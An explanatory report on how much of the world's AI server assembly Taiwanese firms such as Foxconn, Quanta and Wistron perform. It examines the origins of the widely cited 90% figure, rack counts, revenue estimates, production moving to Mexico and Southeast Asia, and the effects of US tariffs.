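# Taiwanese Manufacturers' Share of Global AI Server Assembly

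## What counts as an AI server, and who builds it?

A server is a computer that does work for other machines over a network. An AI server is one with accelerators, chips that handle the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Cloud providers such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which buy servers for very large data centers, also design their own accelerators. The industry calls these custom chips ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits).

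These companies leave most of the assembly to contract manufacturers, the largest of which are the Taiwanese firms Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec. The industry calls such firms original design manufacturers, or ODMs, because they design as well as build hardware that others sell or use under their own names. By common estimates, Taiwanese firms assemble about 90% of the world's AI servers.

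Taiwan's share of AI server assembly can be measured by company or by location. The company share is the part of world output that firms headquartered in Taiwan build, wherever their factories are. The location share is the part built in factories on the island of Taiwan. A Taiwanese firm's plant in Texas adds to the company share but not to the location share. Measuring either share requires first deciding what counts as an AI server and when it counts as built.

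### From finished chip to data center

Nvidia's NVL72 is a useful example because Nvidia's racks dominate AI server shipments in 2026, according to the June 2026 issue of *Server Market Bulletin* from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. The NVL72 is a rack-scale system, a full cabinet that customers buy as one machine. The GB300 version has 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs) and is fully liquid-cooled, according to Nvidia.

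Manufacturers number the stages of server production from L1 to L12. GIGABYTE, a Taiwanese server maker, describes the later stages in its glossary entry *Server Manufacturing Levels* and warns that the scope of each varies by manufacturer and project.

The GPUs reach the server factory already packaged with their memory. For the GB200 version, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis describes a circuit board that carries two GPUs and one CPU, so 72 GPUs need 36 boards. Two boards go into each compute tray, a flat drawer that is a working computer, and the rack holds 18 trays. L6 is the stage that joins the board to a chassis, power supply, cooling parts and basic connections. In GIGABYTE's general scheme, a server at L6 may still lack its processors, but an NVL72 tray already has them because they come with the board. The amount of testing at L6 varies by supplier.

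At L10, workers add whatever the tray still lacks, such as storage, network cards and firmware. They also assemble and check the cold plates that draw heat from the chips, the coolant loops and the quick-release couplings. Then they test the complete tray, which takes time. It has to boot, recognise all its components, pass network and storage checks, and then run under heavy load so that weak parts fail in the factory and not at the customer's. In *Instrumental Taps AI and Accelerated Computing to Speed Server Production With NVIDIA*, Shedletsky calls the manufacture of AI servers and racks a critical bottleneck and blames the complexity of systems like the NVL72, though Instrumental sells a remedy for that problem.

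At L11, workers assemble the trays into a rack. They add the switch trays that link the 72 GPUs, then power distribution, coolant pipes and labelled cables, and make the firmware consistent across all the devices. They then test the whole rack for coolant flow and pressure, leaks, power and heat. SemiAnalysis estimates that one NVL72 draws about 124 kilowatts, so a cooling fault is serious. Nvidia's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories* describes this work at one of Dell's American plants, where employees slide the trays into racks with 1.2 million parts each and test them. Dell can build a rack, test it, ship it, test it again at the customer's site and hand it over within 24 hours. If the customer has ordered many racks, connecting them and testing them as a cluster is L12.

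Companies and analysts use assembly labels such as L6 differently. GIGABYTE uses L6 to mean a "barebones system". The Taipei Times reported forecasts by Edward Lin of the Market Intelligence and Consulting Institute (MIC), a Taiwanese research body, who uses L6 to mean compute-tray assembly. *AI server market boom*, from the Taiwanese technology publisher and research firm DIGITIMES, refers to L6 "boards". Two analysts who quote a share of L6 production may therefore be measuring different work.

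Different companies can handle different stages, so a single NVL72 can easily have two or three builders. A ranking of builders therefore changes with the stage the analyst picks. In its 2025 figures, DIGITIMES broke down the same high-end shipments twice, once by L6 manufacturer and once by L10 manufacturer.

### The companies

Foxconn, also called Hon Hai, is the world's largest electronics contract manufacturer, with 2024 revenue of NT$6.86 trillion (US$216 billion), according to Chen in *Foxconn forecasts over 100% AI server revenue surge in 1Q25*. Quanta, long known for laptops, now gets roughly 84% of its revenue from servers, and about four-fifths of that server revenue comes from AI systems, according to S&P Global (2026). Wistron has changed even faster. AI infrastructure rose from 46% of its revenue in 2024 to 79% in the first quarter of 2026, according to company data in the Taipei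 Times' *AI boom pushes server makers beyond traditional assembly role* (2026). Wiwynn, a Wistron affiliate, serves the largest cloud providers and offers them L10 through L12 integration (Wiwynn, *Rack Integration*). Inventec, like Quanta, made laptops before it moved into servers. Smaller Taiwanese makers include Pegatron, Mitac and GIGABYTE's server arm, Giga Computing.

Several builders are not Taiwanese. Supermicro, in California, designs, builds and sells servers under its own name and reports worldwide output of 5,000 racks a month. Flex, a contract manufacturer based in Texas and legally domiciled in Singapore, advertises services at every level from L1 to L11. Jabil, in Florida, builds servers among many other electronic products. Sanmina, in California, bought the server factories of ZT Systems in 2025. Canada's Celestica makes servers and network switches for cloud providers.

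China has its own server builders. IEIT Systems, formerly Inspur, sells servers under its own brand, mostly in China. Huaqin is an ODM that built its business on phones and laptops, and it has aggressive plans to supply China's AI data centers, according to TrendForce's June bulletin.

The line between an ODM and a branded vendor, a company such as Dell or HPE that sells servers under its own name, is unclear. The American integrator AMAX mentions Supermicro alongside Quanta as a typical ODM, while the research firm IDC ranks Supermicro with Dell.

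### Three ways to assign a server to a country

An analyst can assign a server to a country by its builder's headquarters, the factory's location or the seller's brand. Wistron has opened a plant in Texas to make Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. If Dell sold a rack from that plant, the rack would be Taiwanese by headquarters but American by location and brand. If Wistron built the same rack in Taiwan, it would be American only by brand. If a cloud provider bought it directly from Wistron, it would carry no vendor's brand. Microsoft bought servers this way in 2023, when *Global high-end AI server shipments* (Hsiao, 2023) forecast that all of its high-end AI servers would come directly from its original design manufacturer (ODM) partners.

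IDC classifies servers by who sells them, and its ODM Direct category covers those that an ODM sells directly to the user rather than through a branded vendor. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reported that ODM Direct fell from 64.1% of server revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 50.2% a year later, while Dell rose from 6.3% to 16.5%. Using ODM Direct as a proxy for Taiwan would suggest that Taiwanese manufacturers lost more than a fifth of their share in that year.

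IDC's other quarterly releases, from Seminara and Fernandez (2025), Seminara and Fernandez (2026) and Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, give a longer run:

| Quarter | ODM Direct, share of revenue | ODM Direct, revenue | Dell, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q 2024 | 45.1% | $31.5 billion | 9.7% |
| 4Q 2024 | 50.5% | $41.5 billion | 6.7% |
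| 1Q 2025 | 64.1% | $60.3 billion | 6.3% |
| 2Q 2025 | 60.6% | $66.3 billion | 7.7% |
| 3Q 2025 | 59.4% | $66.8 billion | 8.3% |
| 4Q 2025 | 53.2% | $66.6 billion | 10.0% |
| 1Q 2026 | 50.2% | $61.5 billion | 16.5% |
| 2Q 2026 | 53.9% | $89.7 billion | 13.4% |

ODM Direct's share peaked at 64.1%. By early 2026 it had only fallen back to its level at the end of 2024, and it rose again the next quarter. ODM Direct sales in dollars never fell year on year. Even in the weak first quarter of 2026, they grew by 2.1%, while the market grew by 30.4%.

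More important, Taiwanese firms also build servers for branded vendors, and IDC records that revenue under the vendor's name, so a server sold by Dell may still have been built by a Taiwanese firm. If Taiwanese firms had built every ODM Direct server and every Dell server, their share of revenue would have fallen from 70.4% to 66.7%, or less than four points, while ODM Direct's share alone fell by fourteen. That assumption overstates the Taiwanese share, since Dell does at least some of its own rack assembly and ODM Direct can include ODMs from other countries. Some of the shift was probably real, since Supermicro, which runs its own factories, went from 4.3% to 7.6%. Still, Wistron's AI business made up a growing share of its revenue in the same quarter that ODM Direct looked weakest, which would be odd if branded vendors were displacing Taiwanese firms.

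IDC's market shares also cover servers of every kind. In the first quarter of 2026, servers with GPUs brought in 56.2% of revenue and those with other accelerators about 14%, so about 30% came from servers without accelerators.

### How many AI servers are there?

Calculating Taiwanese manufacturers' share requires a global total, and research firms' forecasts of that total differ widely. For 2026, MIC expects shipments of 4.6 million AI servers. The April issue of TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) forecasts a total "exceeding two million" for the year. An earlier DIGITIMES forecast, in *AI server market boom*, was 1.49 million, but it covered only high-end machines.

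TrendForce's published definition of an AI server is broad. Clarke, in *AI server shipments to leap up 40% in 2023*, gives it as a computer with GPUs, ASICs or FPGAs (chips that the user can reconfigure after manufacture) for AI training and inference (running a finished model). TrendForce's *Navigating the AI Server Market* includes machines at the edge of the network with mid-range GPUs. In January 2026, TrendForce (2026) expected GPU machines to make up 69.7% of the year's AI server shipments and ASIC machines 27.8%.

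DIGITIMES defines "high-end" AI servers as those whose accelerators have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in the most powerful chips. A server with a cheaper GPU and ordinary memory can still count as an AI server, but not a high-end one.

MIC did not define "AI server" when it gave its figure of 4.6 million. In the Taipei Times (2026), MIC's Chris Wei expected shipments of inference servers in 2026 to be about four times those of training servers. Inference can run on much less powerful hardware than training, so MIC may be counting many small machines that DIGITIMES would leave out of its high-end class. This is a guess, but the wider totals support it. MIC expects shipments of 16.6 million servers of all kinds in 2026. DIGITIMES, as Newtalk's *2026年全球AI伺服器出貨 研調估突破250萬台* (2026) reported in October, expects high-end AI servers to pass 15% of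 all shipments for the first time with 2.37 million units, which implies a world total of a little under 16 million. The two firms therefore roughly agree on the total number of servers but disagree on which ones are for AI.

These forecasts quickly go out of date. By its October forecast, DIGITIMES had raised its high-end figure for 2026 from 1.49 million to 2.37 million, and its figure for all AI servers was above 2.5 million. Its figures for 2025 have also changed. Hsiao, in *Global AI server market and industry trends, 2025*, forecast 1.323 million high-end servers for that year, but by September, DIGITIMES's *Global tech supply chains are being reshaped by three key 'battlefields'* (2025) put the figure at 1 million. The October 2026 report gives 56% growth from 2025 to 2026, which implies about 1.5 million for 2025. A share calculated from one of these totals cannot simply be applied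 to another. The gap with MIC narrows for 2027, when DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台* (2026) forecasts 4.65 million AI servers and MIC forecasts 5.4 million.

IDC's revenue figures provide a rough check on shipment estimates. In the second quarter of 2026, IDC recorded $87.4 billion in GPU server revenue at an average price of nearly $170,200, or about 514,000 machines. At that pace, annual shipments would be just over two million, not counting servers with ASICs. IDC also found that GPU server shipments fell by 10.8% over the year while revenue rose by 28.1%. In such a market, a manufacturer's share of units and its share of revenue can move in opposite directions.

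The number of servers also depends on what is counted as one unit. An NVL72 is ordered as a single machine, but it contains 18 compute trays, each of which could be counted as a server. An analyst could also convert its 72 GPUs into the older standard machine, which has eight GPUs, and count it as nine servers.

The choice of unit can affect the Taiwanese share more than anything else. Suppose a Taiwanese firm ships ten NVL72 racks in a month and an American firm ships 90 eight-GPU servers, or 720 GPUs each, and that this is the whole world's output. If each rack counts as one unit, the Taiwanese share is 10 out of 100, or 10%. If each of a rack's 18 compute trays counts as one, the share is 180 out of 270, or 67%. If everything is converted to eight-GPU servers, it is 90 out of 180, or 50%. The public definitions from TrendForce and DIGITIMES cover which chips a server must have but not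 what counts as one unit. This mattered less in 2023, when the eight-GPU server was the normal way to buy Nvidia's best chips.

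## Where does the 90% figure come from, and does it hold up?

The claim that Taiwanese firms build about 90% of the world's AI servers dates back to at least March 2024, when Taiwan's economy ministry presented it to industry leaders. The ministry did not explain how it calculated the figure, and neither did later sources that give the same share. Analysts' estimates that three Taiwanese firms build 80–90% of Nvidia's racks have a clearer basis, but they cover only that product. Revenue figures for AI servers more broadly suggest a share nearer 80% in 2025, and including the servers that Chinese firms build for China would lower it further.

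### The published figures

An earlier figure of about 90%, from TrendForce's *Server Supply Chain Undergoes Realignment* (December 2022), was for Taiwan-based ODMs' share of world server motherboard production. It covered servers of all kinds, and TrendForce did not mention AI servers. The figure also did not measure assembly. TrendForce said Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would give some assembly work to system integrators as well as ODMs. TrendForce cited only its own research for its method.

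The ministry's figures came 15 months later, at a briefing for 20 industry leaders that president-elect Lai Ching-te also attended. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan produces 90% of the world's AI servers*, the ministry credited Taiwan with 83% of all servers, 90% of AI servers and 100% of AI servers from American brands. But Chuang and Ke's *Taiwan delivers over 90% of global AI server shipments, says MOEA* gives "over 90%" of AI server shipments, and says American brands "are expected to" buy all their AI servers from Taiwanese partners. Neither article gives a method for the figures.

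The ministry almost certainly used "Taiwan produces" to mean production by Taiwanese companies anywhere, although the phrase sounds like production in Taiwan. It also credited Taiwanese manufacturers with 78% of the world's laptops, and they make many of those in China. Compal, a large Taiwanese laptop maker, still did 70% of its production there in 2024, according to the French treasury (DG Trésor) note *L'électronique taïwanais surperforme au-delà des semi-conducteurs*.

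In an April 2025 report on American tariffs, DIGITIMES put Taiwanese firms' share of the global server market at over 90%. The figure again covers servers of all kinds, and it is well above the 83% that the ministry had claimed for all servers a year earlier. The published summary gives no method.

In the French note, published in July 2025, DG Trésor put Taiwanese ODMs' share of world AI server production at about 90%, and Foxconn's alone at 40%. A footnote to the 90% figure cites a forecast of the market's size, which doesn't show who builds the servers. The note also classes Wiwynn, a server builder, as a power electronics company. DG Trésor was probably repeating a figure already in circulation.

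It is unclear from these numbers whether the Taiwanese share rose or fell between 2023 and 2025. For servers of all kinds, the apparent dip and recovery from 90% (of motherboards) to 83% to over 90% probably comes from using three different measures. For AI servers, the only figures are two round numbers, 16 months apart, and neither has a stated method.

### Counting Nvidia's racks

Morgan Stanley, the American investment bank, takes a narrower approach. Each month its analysts estimate how many NVL72 racks the main ODMs have shipped, using the companies' reported revenue and their own supply-chain checks. *Why did GB200 NVL72 rack shipments fall in July?* (2025) uses supply-chain observations to explain a drop from about 2,500 racks in June to 2,000 in July. *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in November* (2025) cuts the bank's forecast for the year from 28,000 racks to 27,300, mainly because of comments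 by Quanta's managers on an earnings call.

The brokerage KGI also works from revenue and publishes enough of its figures to show how. KGI's *ODM 財報指引 2H25 GB200/300 需求正向，上修出貨指引* (2025) put Foxconn's AI server revenue for the second quarter of 2025 at NT$312 billion, with 40–50% of that, or NT$125–156 billion, from GB200 systems. A month earlier, KGI's *2025-26 年 ASIC 伺服器市場成長為亮點* (2025) had assumed a price of $3 million a rack, or roughly NT$90 million. Dividing the GB200 revenue by that price gives about 1,400 to 1,700 racks. KGI's own estimate works out at about 1,350, which is 30% of the 4,500 racks it attributed to Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron together. A modest change in the assumed price or in GB200's share of revenue would move the count by hundreds of racks.

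*GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in April 2026* (Kao, Shih and Yen, 2026) gives Morgan Stanley's estimate of the industry total for that month as about 8,300 racks. Foxconn shipped about 3,700 of them, Quanta about 2,100 and Wistron 1,300–1,400. Together the three companies shipped 7,100–7,200, or about 86% of the total.

The full Taiwanese share was probably higher, because Morgan Stanley tracks Wiwynn separately and groups the remaining builders as "others". Kao and colleagues do not claim 90%, but by their counts the share would have reached that figure if Taiwanese firms had built only about 300 of the 1,100–1,200 racks left over.

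KGI's *Robust training & agentic AI demand to drive power, thermal, & optical spec upgrades* (2026) estimates that the same three firms meet 80–90% of demand for Nvidia's racks. This agreement gives the figure some support, but both estimates start from the same companies' revenue, so they could share the same errors.

The Morgan Stanley note is a client document that circulates in an unofficial copy. However, its forecast of 70,000–80,000 racks for 2026 matches the one that Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025) attributed to the bank in December.

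Analysts have found the total number of racks harder to estimate. In July, KGI forecast 20,000 racks for 2025. It raised that to 27,000–28,000 in August, then cut it to 23,000–25,000 in October (KGI, 2025). KGI now estimates 25,000, while Morgan Stanley estimates about 29,000. Neither firm explains the difference.

A method that starts from three companies' revenue is also likely to miss racks that other firms built. In August 2025, KGI's estimates for Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron added up to 26,000–27,500 racks, nearly its whole total for the year. KGI's later range of 80–90% allows for a much larger share by other builders.

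### Who finishes the rack?

The 86% also mixes two stages of production. Foxconn's and Quanta's numbers are for racks, but Wistron's are for compute trays, which Morgan Stanley converts into the number of racks they would fill. Kao and colleagues warn that deliveries of finished racks are probably lower than their counts, because someone still has to assemble and test the racks.

The firm that puts Wistron's trays into racks may not be Taiwanese. Wistron's main customer for GB200 trays in mid-2025 was Dell, according to KGI, and Dell assembles racks at its own American plants. If Dell or another American firm had put all of Wistron's April trays into racks, Foxconn and Quanta would have finished 5,800 of the 8,300 racks, or 70%. Any racks built by Wiwynn and smaller Taiwanese firms would add to the Taiwanese total. The three firms' 86% is best read as a share of completed trays (L10). Their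 share of completed racks (L11) could be anywhere from 70% to 86%.

### The servers that rack counts leave out

Most of Nvidia's chips did not go into these racks in 2025. KGI's July forecast for the year was 20,000 NVL72 racks and 5.19 million Nvidia GPUs for AI training. At 72 GPUs each, the racks would have held 1.44 million GPUs, or 28% of the total. Most of the rest were meant for servers based on HGX, Nvidia's eight-GPU design.

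More companies build HGX servers, including Supermicro, Foxconn, Quanta, Inventec, GIGABYTE and ASUS. KGI estimated that HGX made up over 80% of Supermicro's AI server shipments. Counting only NVL72 racks therefore leaves out most of the AI servers made by Supermicro, Taiwan's largest American competitor.

Racks matter more in 2026, when KGI expects 65,000–70,000 of them, including the first of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. TrendForce expects a total of just over two million AI servers that year. KGI's upper figure of 70,000 racks would be up to 63% of that total if each compute tray counts as a server, but less than 4% if each rack counts as one.

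Custom chips are the other large omission. KGI estimates that AWS took 30,000–35,000 racks with its own Trainium chips in 2025, more than all the Nvidia racks in KGI's count, and will take 40,000–50,000 in 2026. It also expects shipments of more than 70,000 racks with Google's TPU v8 chip. In 2025, KGI assumed prices of $50,000 to $600,000 for a custom-chip rack and $3 million for an Nvidia NVL72, so custom-chip racks make up a much smaller share of revenue than of rack numbers.

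North American manufacturers have a larger role in custom-chip servers. According to KGI, the main builders in mid-2025 were Wiwynn and Jabil for AWS, Quanta and Celestica for Meta, and Quanta, Celestica and Flex for Google. In October 2025, KGI reported that Flex expected orders for custom-chip servers from Google and Microsoft to increase its market share. An 86% share of Nvidia racks cannot be assumed to apply to these servers.

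### A check from revenue

Revenue allows a rough comparison across all these types of server. KGI's July 2025 report includes estimates of AI server revenue for the larger Taiwanese and North American companies:

| Builder | 2024, $ billion | 2025 forecast, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | 25 | 55 |
| Quanta | 13 | 43 |
| Wistron | 6 | 15 |
| Wiwynn | 3 | 11 |
| Supermicro | 15 | 15 |
| Celestica | 3 | 4 |
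| Jabil | 2 | 5 |
| Flex | 1 | 3 |
| **Taiwanese share of the above** | **69%** | **82%** |

The shares in the last row are calculated from KGI's figures. They exclude Dell and HPE to avoid double-counting the servers that Taiwanese firms build for them. Wistron's figure may already include Wiwynn's, but removing Wiwynn lowers each share by only about one percentage point.

KGI's list omits smaller Taiwanese makers such as Inventec and GIGABYTE, but including them would still leave the 2025 share well below 90%. To reach 90%, they would have needed about $119 billion in AI server revenue, nearly as much as the four Taiwanese firms in the table combined. Inventec's total revenue was about $20 billion in 2024, according to DG Trésor, and KGI expected AI servers to make up only 14% of Inventec's sales in 2025.

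Revenue can still understate the Taiwanese share. A manufacturer that buys the GPUs includes their price in its sales, while one that receives them from the customer may record only its own work and parts. Supermicro's revenue also includes a vendor's margin, and the companies' financial years differ. The 69% estimate for 2024 could easily be off by several points, but it is 21 points below the ministry's 90%.

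The table also makes the ministry's 100% figure for American brands hard to accept. Supermicro builds its own servers, and KGI put Supermicro's 2024 AI server revenue at $15 billion, compared with $10 billion for Dell.

KGI's table, unlike the published percentages, applies the same measure to two different years, and it points to a rising Taiwanese share. The likely reason is the arrival of the NVL72. The four Taiwanese firms' AI revenue was set to more than double in 2025 as they began shipping racks in volume, while Supermicro's was flat. The size of the rise in share is uncertain because the 2025 column is a mid-year forecast.

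### Adding China's own servers

KGI's table leaves out Chinese builders such as IEIT Systems and Huaqin, but any calculation of a share of world output has to include them. The rack counts avoid this problem because they cover only Nvidia systems.

A hypothetical shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, outside the servers Chinese firms build for China, Taiwanese firms make 90 of every 100 AI servers. The Chinese numbers below are invented for illustration:

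| Chinese-built servers added to the 100 | Taiwanese share of the new total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 25 | 72% |
| 50 | 60% |

A 90% Taiwanese share of world output would leave 10% for all other builders, including Chinese firms, Supermicro, Celestica, Jabil and Flex. The last four alone account for 18% of KGI's 2025 table. So the 90% figure probably makes sense only for a market that excludes Chinese builders, and even then it looks high for finished servers of every type.

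If the Chinese servers were cheaper than the rest, the effect would be smaller by revenue than by units.

### Foxconn's share and its target

Foxconn has said for some time that it has around 40% of the market. In May 2026, DIGITIMES's *Foxconn tops 40% AI server share, CPO leadership in sight* reported that the company's share was above 40%. Its chairman, Young Liu, put the share at about 40% in a CNBC interview at the end of October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *富士康董事长刘扬伟：要拿下50%AI服务器市场，产能已被预订一空* (2026). He expected about 45% in 2027 and 50% within a few years. *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, November 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think we can grow up to 50 percent."

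Liu did not define the market, but 40% is believable. Foxconn has 37% of the 2024 revenue in KGI's table and 36% of the 2025 forecast, and it shipped about 45% of the Nvidia racks that Morgan Stanley counted for April 2026. Its share can change sharply between quarters. In August 2025, KGI expected Foxconn's share of rack shipments by the three largest builders to rise from 30% in the second quarter to 63% in the third, largely because of orders from Oracle.

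Liu said that customers had booked all of Foxconn's capacity for at least the next year and a half, so demand does not appear to be an obstacle to the target. However, he also warned that overinvestment can ruin a company.

If Foxconn reached 50%, Taiwanese companies' combined share would not necessarily rise, because Foxconn's closest competitors in Nvidia racks, Quanta and Wistron, are also Taiwanese. If Taiwanese firms did hold 90% of the market and Foxconn took its extra ten points entirely from other Taiwanese builders, the total would stay at 90%, but Foxconn would account for more of it.

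## Where are the servers built, and how has that changed?

Before the trade war between the US and China began in 2018, most of the world's servers came from factories in China, many run by Taiwanese firms. Those firms have since moved much of the work to Taiwan, Mexico and Southeast Asia, and they are now setting up plants in Texas. There appears to be no published estimate of the share of AI servers built in Taiwan itself. US import figures suggest it is well below 90% for finished machines, though it is probably higher for the compute trays inside them.

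### Out of China

DIGITIMES estimated that China produced nearly 60% of all the world's servers, not only AI servers, in 2022, down from 70–80% before the trade war. Inventec and Quanta had moved some production back to Taiwan in 2019. DIGITIMES analyst Frank Kung expected that by 2024 China's share would fall to as low as 35% and North America's would rise from under 10% to 15–20%.

Servers made in Taiwan were worth little more than NT$10 billion a year before 2017, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *受惠人工智慧應用需求持續強勁，伺服器產值將續創佳績* (2024). Their annual value passed NT$100 billion in 2020 and NT$400 billion in 2023, then reached NT$426.7 billion in the first seven months of 2024 alone, up 153.9% from the same months of 2023. Over 90% of this output is exported, mostly to the US.

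The ministry also tracked where American buyers got their imported servers:

| Share of US server imports | 2017 | 2019 | 2023 | Jan–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 74.7% | 80.6% | 67.7% | 64.7% |
| Taiwan | 1.9% | 9.5% | 20.5% | 28.3% |
| China | 18.8% | 4.1% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Total imports | $23.4 billion | $31.3 billion | $36.9 billion | $38.6 billion |

Mexico was the main foreign supplier of servers to the US long before the AI boom, though its share was falling until 2024. China made 70–80% of the world's servers but supplied under a fifth of US server imports, probably because factories in China made the boards and partly built machines, and Mexican plants finished them for American customers. China also has a large domestic market.

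Taiwan's gains came largely from AI servers. In 2023, total US server imports fell by 12.1%, but imports from Taiwan rose by 61%, which the ministry attributed to demand for expensive AI machines. Because Taiwan's shipments leaned towards AI, Mexico's share of Nvidia's DGX and HGX servers was probably lower than the popular estimate of about 60%, which TrendForce (2025) relayed from a Tom's Hardware report in April 2025. That estimate was based on all US server imports in 2024 and assumed that Nvidia's followed the same pattern.

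Board assembly, the mounting of chips on circuit boards, was the first stage of server production to move to Southeast Asia. In August 2023, TrendForce's *Server Supply Chain Becomes Fragmented* forecast that the region would have 23% of Taiwanese ODMs' capacity for this work that year and nearly 50% by 2026. Quanta had lines in Thailand, and Inventec also planned to produce there. Foxconn had refitted plants in Hanoi, while Wistron and Wiwynn were expanding in Malaysia.

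There seems to be no public figure for 2026 to compare with that forecast. Trade data can't provide one either, because a board from Vietnam may go to Mexico or Taiwan before it reaches the US inside a server. The region has clearly kept growing, and by 2026 its plants were doing more than board work, but it is unknown whether it reached half of capacity.

### Tariffs and the Mexican exemption

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs that included a 32% tariff on servers from Taiwan. Servers from Mexico could still enter the US duty-free under the USMCA, the trade agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada. DIGITIMES expected that Mexico would gain share and that assembly in the US would shrink, because the tariff would raise costs for American plants. TrendForce's *Mexico Remains as Key Location for ODMs in Server and AI Production* (2025) reported that the ODMs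 used Mexico for system assembly and Southeast Asia for modules.

Mexico's advantage over Taiwan shrank within days. A presidential memorandum of April 11 exempted computers (customs heading 8471) and their parts (8473.30) from the new tariffs. The accounting firm EY noted that the exemption applied from April 5 and that importers would get refunds of any duty already paid. Later that year, US imports of large computers from Taiwan were nearly five times their January level, according to *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* by the economics newsletter Apricitas. The 32% tariff on Taiwan therefore can't explain much of Mexico's later growth. Electronics from China still faced a separate 20% tariff.

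Assembling servers in Mexico still offered protection if the April exemption ended. That exemption was supposed to be temporary, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that electronics tariffs would follow "in a month or two". The USMCA exemption did not depend on the memorandum, and it is unusually favorable to servers.

In a March 2026 case, Pegatron's Texas subsidiary asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection about GB300 NVL72 racks that it assembles and tests in Mexico, using finished compute trays from Taiwan. The agency found in *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) that this work did not turn the trays into a new product. For trade remedies, such as special tariffs on one country's goods, the racks still counted as coming from Taiwan.

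The rack still qualified for the USMCA's preferential rate, even though Customs had called it Taiwanese. It appeared to fail the agreement's usual test of origin, because the trays entered Mexico under tariff code 8471.50 and the rack left under the same code. But the agreement also lists goods that count as North American if they arrive from a member country, and the list includes "digital processing units" under 8471.50. The decision did not cover additional duties, so a future tariff on Taiwanese servers could still apply to racks from Mexico unless it exempted USMCA goods.

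US tariff rules changed again in 2026. On January 14, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, which also covers servers and parts that meet set performance thresholds, according to a notice from the trade association ECIA. Imports for American data centers are exempt, as *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains. In February the Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs, but the ruling left the exemptions for AI goods largely unchanged, according to Horwich's *Much more than microchips* (2026). Mexico's protection under the USMCA also became less certain. The agreement's three members did not extend it for another 16 years and will review it annually instead, according to *Comercio exterior al primer semestre 2026* (2026), from the Mexican rating agency HR Ratings.

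Taiwanese manufacturers had other reasons besides tariffs to build in Mexico. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia urged them to go there, according to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026). Labor is cheaper than in the US, and a container of parts can get from Los Angeles to a border city such as Ciudad Juárez in under two days. Trucks can then take the finished racks, which can weigh more than two tonnes each, to most of the US.

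### What the US imports

The figures for US server imports depend heavily on the customs code. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) uses three codes to track AI hardware: 8471.50 for complete servers, 8471.80 for units such as Nvidia's HGX boards, and 8473.30 for parts. All three also include goods unrelated to AI. American and Taiwanese officials also classify the same shipments differently. Both countries recorded about $13 billion of trade between them under these codes in July 2025, but the US put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan put more under each of the other two.

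Imports were $61.76 billion in 2024, according to DIGITIMES. For 2025, CSIS gives figures for Taiwan and Mexico, and the trade news site Opportimes (2026) gives Commerce Department data for a wider group of computer equipment. For 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Mexico (Taiwan) fact of the day* (2026) quotes Financial Times figures that appear to cover January to May, and Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* (2026) reports figures from the Mexican bank Banamex for the first half of the year.

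| Period and source | What it covers | From Taiwan | From Mexico | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, CSIS | Servers | $86 billion | $80 billion | Not given |
| 2025, Opportimes | Computers and related units | $85.5 billion (34%) | $89.9 billion (36%) | $251.0 billion |
| Jan–May 2026, Financial Times | Servers | $53.5 billion (46%) | $46.9 billion (40%) | About $117 billion |
| Jan–June 2026, Banamex | Servers, as reported | $72.2 billion (36%) | $60.4 billion (34.5%) | See below |

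The Financial Times total and Taiwan's 46% are calculated from Mexico's 40% share.

Banamex's dollar figures and percentages are inconsistent. If $72.2 billion is 36% of imports, the total is about $201 billion, but if $60.4 billion is 34.5%, the total is about $175 billion. The percentages probably cover more than servers, because Banamex puts China's market share in 2017 at 60.4%, while the ministry's figure for servers alone was 18.8%. Banamex's shares for Taiwan and Mexico are also close to those in the Commerce Department's wider category for 2025.

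The Financial Times figures are therefore a better guide to servers, and they show Taiwan ahead of Mexico over the five months. Both sources show Mexico overtaking Taiwan in May, and Banamex's figures show Mexico ahead for the second quarter, with nearly 40% of imports.

These shares put a rough limit on the share of AI servers built in Taiwan. Taiwan supplied about 46% of US server imports by value, but that includes ordinary servers. Servers without accelerators made up about 30% of world server revenue in early 2026, according to IDC. If US imports had the same mix and every ordinary server came from somewhere else, Taiwan would have supplied about 65% of the imported AI servers (46 divided by 70). Some of those were probably trays that American plants still had to put into racks. Taiwan's worldwide share could approach 90% only if buyers outside the US, including those in China, got nearly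 all their AI servers from the island.

### Why exports overstate what Mexico adds

Trade figures can count the same tray twice. Suppose a plant in Taiwan sends $2.5 million of trays to Ciudad Juárez, where workers build them into a $3 million rack for an American customer. Taiwan records an export of $2.5 million and Mexico records one of $3 million, which adds up to $5.5 million for one $3 million rack. If the US records the rack as an import from Mexico, the American figures don't show Taiwan's part in it.

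Mexico exported $82.9 billion of servers in the first half of 2026 and imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan, according to S&P Global's *Mexico's Server Boom Reshapes AI Data Center Supply Chains* (2026). About a third of the value of Mexico's server exports may therefore have arrived from Taiwan as servers. Imports from Taiwan in those six months were nearly double the $15.1 billion for all of 2025.

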